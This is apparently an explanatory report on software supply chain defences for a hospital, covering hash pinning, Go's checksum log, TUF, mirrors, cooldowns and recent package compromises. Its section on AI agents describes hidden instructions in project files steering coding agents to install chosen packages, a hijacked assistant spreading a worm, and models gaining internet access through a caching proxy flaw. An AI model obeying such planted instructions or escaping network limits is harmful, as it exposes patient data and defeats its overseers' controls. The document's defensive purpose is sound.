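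Pinning a file's hash protects the hospital if an intruder alters the package on PyPI after the hospital recorded the hash. It also protects against a false website certificate, which pinning only the version number does not. In October 2026, it came out that eMudhra, a certification authority, had generated eight of its certificates in a way that let anyone recover the private keys. An attacker with one of those keys could have impersonated PyPI to any tool that still trusted eMudhra. pip, uv and Conda released updates, but a user upgrading pip would have had to download the fix over a connection open to the same attack. Nesbitt notes that the advice to Python users included a command for upgrading pip with a pinned hash, which solves that problem.

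A pinned hash still can't show whether the bytes "were ever the right bytes" (Nesbitt 2026, *Signing is for the bad days*). An engineer who misspells a library's name and gets an attacker's package will pin that package's hash. The same risk returns at every upgrade, when the engineers usually take the new hash from PyPI. A hash also doesn't restrict what the package's code does once it runs. The documentation recommends adding `--only-binary :all:`, which makes pip refuse packages it would have to build from source. This prevents build code from running on the hospital's machine during installation.

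Engineers should also test that such settings work. In May 2026 a contributor to Nx, a JavaScript build tool, installed a malicious package 77 minutes after it was published, although the project's settings required a seven-day wait. The project used a version of pnpm too old to support the setting, so pnpm ignored it and continued the installation. The hospital can test its setup by changing one character of a hash and checking that the installation fails.

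### Go's checksum database

Go, a programming language developed at Google, closes most of the gap at the first download. The hospital probably depends on Go code even if its engineers write only Python, because Docker and Kubernetes, two widely used tools for running containers, are written in it. Go publishes code in units called modules. When a developer adds a version of a module that the project hasn't used before, the following happens:

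1. The `go` command downloads the module, by default from a mirror that Google runs, and computes a hash of its contents.
2. It asks the checksum database, a public log also run by Google, for the hash of that version. If nobody has requested the version before, the database fetches the module itself and adds the hash to the log.
3. It checks the log's signature with a public key that comes with Go. It then uses hash tree proofs to check that the log contains the entry, and that the log still includes everything it held when this machine last looked.
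4. If the two hashes match, it saves the hash in a file called go.sum, which works like a lockfile for later downloads. If they differ, it stops.

In *Swift Package Registry Service*, a forum discussion about a registry for Apple's Swift language, one participant asked what such a log would do against an attacker who intercepts a developer's connections to both the code's source and the registry. In Go's design, the attacker can send the hospital an altered module, but its hash won't match the log, and the attacker can't forge a log entry without the log's private key.

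Google, which holds that key, could sign a false version of the log and show it only to the hospital. But the hospital's `go` command would store the false version and report an error as soon as it received the public one, because neither could extend the other. Anyone with both signed versions could then prove that Google had issued them. To avoid this, Google would have to keep showing the hospital the false log indefinitely. The mirror and the log therefore can't serve one customer a special file without a serious risk of discovery.

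Go accepts whatever file its checksum database recorded first. If a module's author, or a thief using the author's account, publishes malicious code, the database will record its hash like any other. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) therefore recommends that maintainers monitor transparency logs for releases they didn't make. Companies usually exclude their private modules from the database to keep the names secret, so Go doesn't check those modules on first download.

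A registry can protect its packages without a log of this kind. Under The Update Framework, which Justin Cappos, who worked on the 2008 study, developed, the registry signs its list of packages and hashes with several keys, some of which it can keep offline. According to NYU's *Contrasting Transparent Logs and The Update Framework* (2020), both approaches give package managers signed hashes, so they don't have to trust the server. Either should protect against a server like the one in Ryan's experiment, where the attacker had no signing keys, as long as the package manager does the check. Other languages could also adopt a log like Go's, and transparency.dev's *add tamper checking to a package manager* links to a demonstration for Rust's and Python's package managers.

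### Why most tools leave verification off

Ryan attributes the gaps to deliberate design choices, limited resources and the difficulty of making checks that are easy for developers to use. Strict hash checks sometimes break harmless installations. Go 1.27, for example, changed how its standard library compresses files. Nesbitt warned that Go programs would therefore produce archives with different bytes, which might no longer match pinned hashes. (Go's own module hashes cover the unpacked files, so a change in compression doesn't affect them.) Nesbitt also noted that when uv began to enforce a hash requirement it had previously ignored in some files, installations that used to pass could fail. A maintainer who turns on strict checks for everyone can expect complaints from thousands of users whose packages are fine.

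Without a lockfile, a package manager has nothing to compare the first download with, unless the registry provides something like Go's log. The registry has to build and run such a log, and package manager developers often don't control the registry.

Missing signatures are perhaps the hardest obstacle to checking them at download. So few packages have attestations that pip would be useless if it refused the rest. Older releases usually have none. Nicole Harris, who works on PyPI's design, says in Help Net Security's *PyPI makes release attestations easier to find with new security tab* (2026) that a release without attestations isn't necessarily malicious. If pip checked only the attestations it received, a malicious server could avoid the check by leaving them out.

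### Recording the signer in the lockfile

Ryan proposes recording the signer's identity in the lockfile. According to Nesbitt, the design relies on Sigstore's identity-based signing and a transparency log. When the hospital first installs a library, its lockfile would record the hash and the signer, for example the release workflow of a certain GitHub repository. An upgrade changes the hash but normally not the signer, so the package manager could require a signature from the same workflow and refuse a version without one. Packages that have never had signatures would install as they do now.

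A usable lockfile format has to allow ordinary changes, such as the new tag that many projects create for each release, so it would probably record the repository and workflow and ignore the branch or tag. It would also need a way to approve a legitimate move to a new repository.

The JavaScript package manager pnpm has offered a looser version since November 2025, a setting that refuses a release if its evidence of origin is weaker than that of an earlier release. Santos-Grueiro found that only 17.5% of attacked packages had any such evidence on their earlier releases, so the setting had nothing to compare for the rest. Recording the signer would have the same limit until more projects sign, and it wouldn't stop an attacker who takes over the project's real workflow.

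Python's standard lockfile format, pylock.toml, has a field for the publisher's identity, but the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why pylock.toml Includes Digital Attestations* says that neither pip nor uv checks it before installing. It advises people to read the field when reviewing lockfile changes, since a changed or missing publisher is easy to see there. Trail of Bits has been working on letting pip use plugins to do the check. For PHP, Packagist lists attestation checks in Composer among its longer-term plans.

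## Installing from mirrored package sources

Most package managers check little by default, and the hospital installs software in many places, including engineers' laptops, build servers and rented GPU machines. If each machine does its own checking, a single misconfigured machine can let a bad package in. The hospital can instead route all installations through its own server and check packages there. How much this helps depends on what the server stores and whether it still connects to the public registry.

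### Four ways to get a package

With direct download, every machine fetches packages from PyPI itself. A caching proxy is a server inside the organization that fetches a package from the public registry when someone first requests it, then keeps a copy for later requests. A pre-mirrored package source holds packages that staff copied and checked in advance, so installation doesn't require the public registry. The organization can also install packages that a third party, such as a Linux distribution, has rebuilt from source code.

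| Arrangement | What the hospital has to trust | What still connects to the internet | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct download | The registry, every publisher, and the settings on each machine | Every machine that installs software | Nothing to run |
| Caching proxy | The registry and publishers, plus the proxy's software and administrators | The proxy, whenever someone wants a package it hasn't stored | A server, storage for the packages in use, and some user support |
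| Pre-mirrored source | The publishers, the staff who check packages, and the key that signs the list of packages | Only the machine that fetches new packages | Staff time for each request, and slower access to new versions |
| Rebuilt by a third party | The authors of the source code, and the rebuilder's staff and machines | Whatever fetches from the rebuilder, which may itself be a proxy or mirror | Little money, but fewer packages and often older versions |

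*Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old* (Jurković, 2026) describes a proxy that a company put in front of npm, PyPI and three other registries. In its first twelve days, the proxy blocked 71 downloads because the releases were too new. Those that Jurković looked at were ordinary releases of popular JavaScript tools. Many package managers can enforce such a wait themselves, but the setting protects only the project that contains it, and a colleague's laptop or a forgotten build file may not have it. The proxy also logs who downloaded what, so after an attack the company can find the affected machines with one search.

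A machine can still bypass the proxy unless the network prevents it. Cloudflare's documentation for Gateway, its web traffic filter for companies, gives two rules that allow npm downloads from a company's own mirror and block them from every other address. Gateway identifies downloads by the form of their web address and lets through anything it can't classify, so it is better at catching machines that someone forgot to configure than at stopping deliberate evasion.

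A pre-mirrored source costs more, mostly because it takes more staff time. Storage is a serious expense only if the hospital copies everything. Undated documentation from Anaconda, a company that distributes Python software, puts a full copy of PyPI at close to 10 terabytes, and the registry has probably grown since. A full copy would also include any malicious packages that PyPI hadn't yet removed. Anaconda's tools can instead limit a mirror to chosen packages and versions, which suits a hospital better.

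Rebuilding protects against a different problem, a published file that doesn't match its source code. An attacker who uploads an altered program file to PyPI doesn't reach Debian's users directly, because Debian compiles its own. Debian also puts each new version in a branch called unstable first and moves it to the next branch after 2 to 10 days (Nesbitt, 2026, *Package managers need to cool down*). Malicious source code can still get through. In 2024, an attacker who had spent a long time winning the trust of the maintainer of XZ Utils, a compression library, planted a backdoor that reached Debian's unstable branch.

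The hospital then depends on the rebuilder's machines, and reproducible builds can reduce that dependence. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file. Several organizations can then build the package separately and compare hashes, so an attacker would have to tamper with all their builds in the same way to avoid detection. The package managers Nix and Guix, designed with reproducibility in mind, build each package in an isolated environment, mainly to make builds repeatable. According to a Nix security notice cited in *Package Manager Sandboxing* (Nesbitt, 2026), the isolation isn't primarily a security mechanism.

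Solarin and colleagues found that many rebuilds don't match. Nobody outside NVIDIA can rebuild the closed-source libraries that the hospital's GPU software relies on, so some of its packages will always come prebuilt from the vendor.

### Filling a mirror

Suppose an engineer needs a new version of transformers, and the hospital runs a pre-mirrored source. The package could go through these steps:

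1. The engineer requests an exact name and version. A tool then lists everything else that the package needs. AWS's *Dependency Mirroring for Air-Gapped Builds* provides a command that produces such a list for Python and Node.js projects, with one name and version per line.
2. A quarantine machine downloads the files without installing them. It has internet access, but it holds no patient data and can't reach the hospital's network. It refuses packages that exist only as source code, because even fetching those can run their build code.
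3. The machine hashes each file and compares the result with a reference from a separate source, if there is one. If the package has an attestation, the machine verifies it and checks that it names the expected repository.
4. Scanners search the files for known vulnerabilities and suspicious code.
5. A disposable container with no network access and no passwords installs the packages and runs the hospital's tests.
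6. A member of staff approves or rejects the package. The system records the decision with the hashes, the test results and a date for reviewing it again.
7. The hospital generates a new index, the list of packages and hashes that a package manager reads, and signs it.
8. It publishes the index and files as a read-only snapshot with a date, such as 2026-12-01. Later approvals go into a new snapshot, and nobody changes the old one.
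9. For a network with no internet connection, staff carry the snapshot in on a drive. Anaconda's *Mirroring channels and packages* describes a similar route, in which an administrator fills the internal source from an archive file. A server inside verifies the index signature and every hash before it offers the packages.

The attestation check needs a person to handle exceptions, because genuine releases often lack the evidence it requires. Santos-Grueiro tested pnpm's rule, which blocks releases with weaker evidence of origin than earlier ones. The rule blocked the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most-downloaded npm packages, and a single security fix that maintainers had published by hand caused 14 of these failures. A hospital that automatically rejected every such release would sometimes reject a security fix it needed.

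Scanners also raise false alarms. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that current tools for PyPI wrongly flag 15% to 30% of packages, largely because harmless and malicious packages make similar calls, such as encoding data and sending it over the network. The paper's system, which uses language models to interpret what code does, raised 2 false alarms in tests where existing tools raised around 2,000. If most alarms are false, reviewers will probably stop reading them carefully.

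Testing can miss code that waits for a certain date or checks whether it is running in a test environment. *ZitPit* (Taylor, Brousseau and colleagues, 2026), an open-source system for admitting outside software, therefore splits approval into separate permissions. A new package may at first only be downloaded or unpacked. The system can then allow it to build without network access, to run tests without secrets, and finally to run on a developer's machine.

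Because pip does not check the signature on the index, the server that imports the snapshot has to do it. The hospital can also generate a requirements file with hashes from the signed index, so that pip compares each file with a hash that the hospital approved.

Staff should approve individual files instead of version numbers. Until recently, someone with a stolen token could add a file to an old PyPI release, and a mirror with that version approved would have copied the file at its next update. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) announced a limit designed to prevent this. PyPI knew of no attacks that had used this method, but it warns users not to rely on the limit yet because they cannot confirm that a release is closed.

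### Urgent fixes and bad versions

When attackers are already exploiting a flaw, the hospital can't wait for the next monthly snapshot. It needs a faster route that skips any waiting period but keeps the hash check, the scan and a short test, and requires a second person to approve the exception. The hospital then publishes a new snapshot that changes only the fixed package, so engineers don't have to test dozens of other changes at the same time.

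Taylor and colleagues list slow approvals and frequent emergency exceptions among the drawbacks of such a system, and warn that people will bypass it if it is too brittle. Speed of access is less of a problem. In their test on five public code repositories, approved copies on the local disk responded in 32 to 44 milliseconds, compared with 433 to 1,062 milliseconds for the public servers. The test timed only the first request, but a nearby copy should usually be faster for whole files too.

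To remove a bad version, the hospital has to withdraw the snapshots that contain it, block that exact version, and use its download log to find the machines that need cleaning. Making a new snapshot isn't enough, because the old ones still contain the bad version and some machines have already installed it. On Jurković's proxy, one line in a blocklist stops downloads of a version, including copies already in the cache.

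A mirror can also keep a malicious package long after its source has disappeared. *Beyond Takedown* (2026) measured this for Go, whose packages usually pass through a mirror. At least 1,577 malicious artifacts had entered the mirror's distribution path before their repositories vanished from GitHub. The hospital's mirror has the same weakness, so somebody has to remove affected packages as security advisories appear.

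### What a mirror can do with signed packages

Suppose the hospital uses a public mirror that another organization runs, and that every package on it has a valid signature from its publisher. An intruder on the mirror can't alter the packages unnoticed but can still choose which ones to serve. The Update Framework's *Security*, part of the documentation for a system that protects software updates, describes several attacks that use only genuine files:

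- In a rollback attack, the mirror serves an older version than the one the hospital has already seen, perhaps one with a known flaw.
- In a freeze attack, the mirror keeps serving the same list of packages. The hospital's machines find no updates and conclude that they are up to date.
- In a mix-and-match attack, the mirror combines packages that were never current at the same time. It might pair the newest transformers with an old version of a library that handles its downloads.

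A mirror that stopped synchronizing because its disk filled up has the same effect as a freeze attack. Package hashes don't detect either problem, because the files are exactly what their publishers released. The hashes don't show which versions in the collection are current or when somebody last confirmed that.

### The Update Framework

The Update Framework (TUF) supplies that information by dividing the registry's signing among several roles, each with its own keys. TUF's *Roles and metadata* defines four required roles. The expiry times in the table come from *PEP 458* (Kuppusamy, Diaz and colleagues, 2013), a proposal to use TUF for PyPI.

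| Role | What it signs | Suggested expiry for PyPI |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys that may sign for each role, and how many signatures each role needs | One year |
| Targets | The hash and size of every package file | One year for the top-level lists, one day for the lists that name individual files |
| Snapshot | The version numbers of all the current targets lists | One day |
| Timestamp | The hash of the current snapshot list | One day |

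A package manager that uses TUF starts with a copy of the root list, which came with the program. To install something, it does the following:

1. It downloads the timestamp file and checks the signature, the expiry date, and that the version number isn't lower than the last one it saw.
2. It downloads the snapshot list and compares its hash with the one in the timestamp file.
3. It downloads the targets list that covers the package and checks that its version is the one in the snapshot list.
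4. It downloads the package and compares its hash and size with the targets list.

If the mirror serves an old list, its version number is too low. If it mixes old and new lists, they don't match the snapshot. If it freezes everything on December 1, the timestamp file expires on December 2, after which the package manager reports a problem instead of concluding that no updates exist. TUF can't make a dishonest mirror deliver the update, but it ensures that the hospital notices within a day and can get the update elsewhere.

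The timestamp file is separate from the snapshot file to keep it small, because package managers download it every time. Its key has to stay on a server that signs new files automatically, where an intruder could steal it. Signing snapshots with a different key lets a registry store the snapshot key offline, although PEP 458 would keep both keys online so that new uploads appear at once.

The file has to be re-signed constantly, so if the automatic signing breaks down, every package manager stops installing once the file expires. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls this regular signing "by far the most controversial part of TUF", because it addresses a narrow threat. The hospital could use TUF for its own mirror, but a one-day expiry would not work on an isolated network that gets a new snapshot once a month. The expiry would have to be longer than the gap between deliveries,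 perhaps 40 days, and a freeze could go unnoticed for that long.

Thresholds protect the most important keys. Suppose five people, A to E, each hold one root key, and the root list requires three signatures:

- A thief who steals the keys of A and B can't sign anything that a package manager will accept.
- C, D and E then sign version 2 of the root list, which replaces A and B with two new holders, F and G. A package manager that has version 1 checks that at least three of the old holders signed the change, and that at least three of the holders in the new list did too. C, D and E count toward both. After the update, the stolen keys are useless.
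- If A and B had lost their keys, the same three people could have replaced them in the same way.
- If the thief gets a third key before the replacement, the thief can sign a false root list. The registry then has to deliver a new one by another route, such as a new version of the package manager.

If each key has a 5% chance of theft in a year, and the thefts are independent, a registry with a single root key loses control of it with a probability of 5%. With five keys and a threshold of three, the probability that at least three are stolen is

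10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012,

or about 1 in 860. The calculation is the same for losing too many keys to sign. By contrast, requiring all five signatures would leave the registry stuck if any one key was lost, which has a probability of about 23%. The benefit disappears if the thefts aren't independent, for example because all five holders keep their keys on laptops that the same administrator manages.

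PyPI has not adopted TUF. The proposal to do so dates from September 2013 and is still marked "Accepted" rather than "Final". In July 2026, Python's *Packaging PEPs* listed it among proposals that may not be implemented yet. Its developers found that it would require drastic changes to PyPI's code, and moved their work to a separate service that a registry could connect to.

A single list of all files would be too large to download for every installation, so Kuppusamy and colleagues proposed splitting the 2.3 million files that PyPI had in 2019 into 16,384 lists of about 139 files each. A returning user would then download 5% to 9% more data per package. If PyPI adopted the design, it would protect users only against mirrors and the network that delivers PyPI's files, because an intruder inside PyPI could use the online keys to sign false lists.

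### Internal and invented names

Package managers fetch packages by name, and attackers can exploit this without touching any existing package. In typosquatting, they register a name that differs from a popular one by one or two letters. In dependency confusion, which the researcher Alex Birsan disclosed in 2021, they exploit the names of companies' internal packages.

Suppose the hospital keeps a private package called ward-triage, at version 1.4, on its own server, and its engineers configure pip to search both that server and PyPI. An attacker who learns the name, perhaps from a published configuration file, uploads a package called ward-triage to PyPI as version 99.0. Because pip gives neither source priority, it installs the highest version it finds, which is the attacker's.

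A single source that chooses between packages with the same name prevents this. With Private Packagist, a hosted service for PHP packages, the administrator ranks the repositories, and a package that exists in several comes from the highest-ranked one. Cloudflare documents a rule that allows an internal package name to be downloaded only from the company's own server. A pre-mirrored source doesn't fetch anything on request, so the attacker's package would have to get through the hospital's own intake.

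Language models that write code sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. Attackers can register the invented names with malicious code, a practice called slopsquatting. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026, revised in November) is the newest measurement of the problem. In April, five models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek each answered about 40,000 programming questions. Churilov extracted the package names from their code and install commands, and checked them against the live registries in two rounds at least 12 hours apart.

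Depending on the model, between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions were invented, and between 1 in 47 and 1 in 29 answers contained at least one invented name. All five models did worse on Python, the language the hospital uses, than on JavaScript. The same 104 invented names appeared in all five models' answers, so an attacker who registered one could reach users of several companies' models at once.

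Attackers seem to have registered few of the invented names so far. Of 2,282 names, 25 appeared in a registry within about six months, and at least one of them contained malware. But at least 23 other names the models suggested had belonged to malicious packages that the registries removed. The models invented names at rates close to those an earlier study found for commercial models in 2024, and far below the 21.7% it found for open-source ones. Newer models have come out since April, and Churilov didn't test agents that can look a package up before recommending it, so current tools may do better.

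Smaller models that run on an engineer's own computer may do worse. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) collected 823 package mentions from such models, and a classifier flagged 179 of them. Half of the flagged names weren't on PyPI. The other half, including `faiss` and `skimage`, were on PyPI, so pip would install them without an error, but their records looked suspicious. The real packages are called `faiss-cpu` and `scikit-image`.

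If an engineer tries to install a package with an invented name from the hospital's pre-mirrored source, the installation fails because the package isn't there. A caching proxy would fetch the package from PyPI as soon as an attacker had registered the name. However, a mirror only moves the decision about whether to trust a package to the person who approves requests. That person should check that the package has a real project behind it, especially if the name came from a language model.

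### Cooldowns

A cooldown blocks a new version until it has been public for a set time. If the registry removes a malicious version before the cooldown ends, the hospital never receives it. Otherwise, the hospital can install it from the end of the cooldown until the registry removes it. With a seven-day cooldown, a version that PyPI removes after three hours can't reach the hospital, while one that PyPI removes after 20 days can reach it for 13 days.

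A cooldown delays fixes as well as attacks. If a fix for the hospital's software comes out today, a seven-day cooldown leaves the flaw open for another week. A mirror adds its own delay. If the hospital publishes a snapshot every 30 days and accepts only versions at least a week old, a fix arrives between 7 and 37 days after its release, unless it goes through the urgent route.

A short cooldown before installing new releases would have stopped most known attacks. Nesbitt cites an analysis by William Woodruff in which eight of ten supply chain attacks had a window of opportunity of less than a week. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 41 malicious releases from 12 incidents, and a strict one-day cooldown blocked 36 of them. All five hijacks that Jurković timed were over within five hours. These samples make cooldowns look better than they are, because they leave out attacks that nobody has discovered.

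Cooldowns have spread quickly. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida et al., 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that use Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates. Between July 2025 and April 2026, 135 of them adopted its cooldown. Nearly all that kept it set one general delay, and 64.3% of these delays were seven days. Few set different delays for major and minor updates. Dependabot has since made a three-day wait its default, and pnpm waits one day.

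Cooldowns, which delay the installation of new releases, can be weaker than they appear. By default, pnpm waits one day, but it installs a newer version if no older one fits the project's requirements. It enforces the delay strictly only if the user sets it explicitly. When Dependabot updates GitHub Actions, the reusable build steps that many projects rely on, it counts from the date of the underlying commit, so a version committed 100 days ago but released yesterday passes a seven-day cooldown.

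Tools handle security fixes differently during the cooldown. Dependabot skips the cooldown for security updates, and Hex lifts it when the version in use has a published advisory. With npm and pnpm, users must list the packages to exempt. For the hospital's mirror, basing exceptions on advisories is safer than basing them on the author's release notes, because an attacker could describe a malicious release as an urgent fix.

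Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* accepts short cooldowns as a safety net but argues against relying on them, because they don't identify malicious code or distinguish an urgent fix from an attack. Sonatype sells a competing product, a firewall that screens packages, but the objection is fair. A cooldown works because somebody else examines the release in the meantime. If nearly everyone waited, attacks that only become visible on victims' machines would take longer to find. Security companies reduce this risk by scanning new releases as they appear.

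### AI agents that install software

All of these arrangements give a person a chance to notice a strange package name or read a warning before installing. Coding agents, AI systems that carry out programming tasks on their own, reduce that chance. Taylor and colleagues describe how a developer can tell an agent to set up a project, and the agent may download it, install its packages and run its scripts before anyone looks. Nesbitt notes that agents increase both the number of installations and the damage a bad one can do.

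The damage can be large because agents typically run with the same permissions as the user, as NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* points out. At the hospital, this could mean access to patient messages. An attacker may not need to guess which package the agent will choose, because instructions hidden in a project's files could make it install a particular one. The security company Mandiant reported that an attacker hijacked a coding assistant's session and used poisoned package recommendations to spread a worm through roughly 100 internal repositories.

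Asking a person to approve each action is a limited safeguard. Nesbitt cites a report from Anthropic that users approve about 93% of permission prompts. Reviewing an agent's tools in advance also can't catch malicious code published later. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration by researchers at the company SafeDep, who used a harmless script that required a package without fixing its version. An attacker could publish a malicious version after the review, and the agent would install that version the next time it ran the script.

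A dated snapshot blocks this attack because it doesn't contain the later version, and the hospital can let agents install only from that snapshot. Pinning the version and hash in a lockfile would also work, but only if every script's author does it. NVIDIA's OpenShell, a sandbox for agents, lets the package manager connect to an approved registry while blocking the agent's own program from doing so. Microsoft's *Registry Proxy and Air-Gapped Installs* describes how APM, a tool that installs components for agents, can fetch all of them through a company's mirror.

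The package server also needs protection from the agents that use it. In July, OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had gained internet access through a previously unknown flaw in a package caching proxy.

A static mirror exposes less than a live proxy because it has no internet connection. A proxy accepts requests from the isolated network and connects to the internet to answer them, so a flaw in its software can open a way out of the isolated network. It often also holds passwords for private registries. A static mirror only serves files already on its disk, so someone who took control of it would still have no route to the internet, provided the network around it is also closed. A separate machine fetches new packages from the internet, and agents can't send it requests.

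The static mirror's software can still have flaws, and an attacker who controls the server could serve altered packages to every machine that doesn't check hashes. A malicious package that got through the intake will run just as it would have from PyPI. Without internet access, it can't easily send patient data out, but it could still change or delete the data. Known flaws also stay in a snapshot until the next snapshot replaces it, and an agent inside the network may be able to find and exploit them. A package mirror doesn't cover model files. The transformers library normally downloads these from Hugging Face when a program first loads them, so the hospital has to copy them in advance and switch the library to its offline mode.

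## What recent package compromises show about signing

Between December 2024 and May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of Ultralytics, LiteLLM, axios and TanStack, all popular and trusted software. The packages they uploaded with stolen credentials had no attestations, which was a warning sign if the project's normal releases had them. But when attackers took over a project's release workflow, the malicious versions came with genuine attestations.

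### Ultralytics

Ultralytics is a Python library for recognizing objects in images. *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) describes four malicious versions from December 4 to 7, 2024, that installed a cryptocurrency miner on the victim's machine.

The attackers first altered the build cache used by the Ultralytics project's GitHub release workflow, so the workflow itself built and published malicious packages. According to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024), version 8.3.41 appeared at 20:51 UTC on December 4 and stayed on PyPI for about 12 hours. Version 8.3.42, also malicious, came out three and a half hours after 8.3.41 was removed and stayed up for an hour. On December 7, the attackers uploaded two more versions directly, using an API token that still worked although the project had moved to trusted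 publishing. One of these, 8.3.45, stayed up for about eight hours.

PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains how attestations, which PyPI had launched only weeks earlier, helped investigators. The first two versions had attestations with matching entries in Sigstore's log, so the project's workflow must have published them. The malicious code was therefore either in the repository or had entered during the build, and investigators traced it to the cache. The last two versions had no attestations and matched no activity in the repository, so investigators could tell that somebody had used a token to bypass the workflow.

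This evidence helped only the people who looked at it. pip doesn't check attestations, so users who installed 8.3.45 got no warning that the usual attestation was missing. PyPI also concluded that if a project uses trusted publishing for some time and never uses its old token, that is a strong sign that the project no longer needs the token and PyPI can revoke it.

### LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a Python library for calling models from many companies through one interface. The hospital might use it to compare its own model with commercial ones. On March 24, 2026, at 10:39 UTC, attackers uploaded version 1.82.7 to PyPI, and 1.82.8 soon afterwards. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), both versions contained code that collected cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a web address that looked like LiteLLM's own.

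The attackers reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a program its build system ran to scan software for known vulnerabilities. *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (Datadog Security Labs, 2026) traces the campaign to a compromise of Trivy on March 19. In *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), LiteLLM's founders, Dholakia and Jaff, name three mistakes that let the campaign reach their company. They hadn't pinned Trivy's version, they ran all build steps in one shared environment, and they kept long-lived publishing credentials there. The altered scanner could therefore read the PyPI token.

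The malware had a bug that made it start endless copies of itself. Trend Micro says users discovered the attack when their machines crashed. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the first report arrived 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, and PyPI quarantined the package after 2 hours and 32 minutes. LiteLLM puts the exposure at about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure is probably more accurate because PyPI received the uploads and imposed the quarantine.

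Users downloaded the malicious versions of LiteLLM more than 119,000 times in about two and a half hours. The package normally has 15 to 20 million installations a week, or roughly 1,700 a minute, which would make about 258,000 in that time. PyPI therefore estimates that 40% to 50% of installations took the newest version. Users who had pinned an older version were safe. LiteLLM's official container image, for example, was unaffected because its build pins every dependency.

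Attestations did not help in this case. LiteLLM published from CircleCI, a build service that PyPI did not support for trusted publishing, so its normal releases had no attestations either. Comparing the published packages with the source code would have worked better, because no malicious code had reached the repository's main branch. After the attack, LiteLLM checked its previous 20 releases by hashing each published file, scanning it for signs of the malware and comparing its contents with the corresponding commit. LiteLLM has since moved to trusted publishing.

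### axios

axios is a JavaScript library that programs use to make web requests. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack* gives it over 100 million downloads a week and reports that experts attribute the attack to North Korean hackers. They spent about two weeks deceiving its lead maintainer, Jason Saayman, whose account Solar Designer (2026), a security researcher, copied to a public mailing list.

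The attackers posed as the founder of a real company and invited Saayman to a Slack workspace with the company's branding and apparently fake staff profiles. They then arranged a video meeting, where Saayman saw a message that something on the computer was out of date. Saayman installed the missing item, which was a program that gave the attackers control of the computer and, with it, the maintainer's npm account.

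On March 31, 2026, at 00:21 UTC, attackers published axios 1.14.1, followed by 0.30.4 about 39 minutes later. They left the axios code alone and added a dependency called plain-crypto-js, whose name imitates a real package. They had published its first version 18 hours earlier, perhaps so that it wouldn't look brand new. According to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Axios Supply Chain Attack via Compromised npm Account* (2026), the dependency ran a malicious script after installation. npm's current version would have blocked that script by default, but it was released only in July.

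VentureBeat (2026) reports that the security company Huntress saw the first infection after 89 seconds and confirmed at least 135 compromised systems among its customers. Outsiders noticed the attack around 01:00, about 40 minutes after it began. When users reported it on the project's page, the attackers used the stolen account to delete the reports. Another axios developer contacted npm directly, and npm removed the malicious versions at 03:15, nearly three hours after the first upload.

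The missing evidence of origin for axios 1.14.1 was a clear warning sign, because Endor Labs found that every legitimate 1.x release had come from GitHub Actions through trusted publishing. The attacker published 1.14.1 with a stolen token, and the repository had no commit or tag for it. pnpm would have blocked the version for users who had turned on its rule against weaker evidence of origin. Recording the expected signer in the lockfile, as Ryan proposes, would also have worked. The maintainer's account could still publish by hand, even though the project had, according to VentureBeat, adopted every defense the security community recommended. As long as manual publishing is possible, trusted publishing doesn't protect users who never check for it.

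The attack also reached a workflow that OpenAI uses to sign its Mac applications so that Apple's system can recognize them as genuine. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) reports that this workflow downloaded and ran axios 1.14.1 while it had access to the signing certificate. With that certificate, the attackers could have signed their own programs as OpenAI's. OpenAI concluded that the malware had probably not copied the certificate, because of the order in which the steps ran, but replaced it anyway. It blamed the workflow's configuration, which identified a build step by a movable tag instead of a fixed commit and set no waiting period for new packages.

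### TanStack

The attack on TanStack, on May 11, 2026, spread further than the other three and prompted the most debate about attestations. Between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, the attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages, two per package. They stole no npm token. They uploaded the versions through TanStack's own trusted publishing arrangement, according to the GitHub Advisory Database's *Malware in @tanstack/* packages exfiltrates cloud credentials, GitHub tokens, and SSH keys* (2026).

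SLSA's maintainers describe three weaknesses that the attackers combined:

1. One of TanStack's workflows ran automatically on changes proposed by outsiders, and it ran their code with the repository's own privileges. The attackers proposed a change that contained malicious code.
2. That code altered a package cache that the release workflow would later use, because GitHub lets workflows with different triggers share a cache.
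3. When the release workflow ran, it loaded the malicious code from the cache. The code copied the workflow's identity token from memory and used it to publish directly to npm.

TanStack's *Postmortem* shows how little the maintainers could have noticed. The attackers' altered cache had been in place for almost eight hours when the maintainers accepted two ordinary bug fixes, each of which started the release workflow. The tests failed both times, so the workflow skipped its normal publishing step, but the malware had already published the packages.

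Once installed, the malware collected cloud, GitHub and npm credentials. It also spread as a worm, looking up which other packages the victim maintained and publishing infected versions of them. SLSA's maintainers count more than 170 affected packages, including some from the French AI company Mistral AI and the automation company UiPath. According to a later *Security Update* from LiteLLM, two of the malicious packages were on PyPI.

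Mistral (2026) traced its part of the attack to one developer's device. Malicious versions of its client libraries were available on npm and PyPI for about three hours each. The npm versions did nothing, because they referred to a file that did not exist. The PyPI version, 2.4.6, could run on Linux as soon as a program loaded it. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mistralai package* notes that Mistral's repository contained no tag, commit or release run for that version. So the worm, which began with genuine attestations, produced at least one package that nobody could have traced to the project's source.

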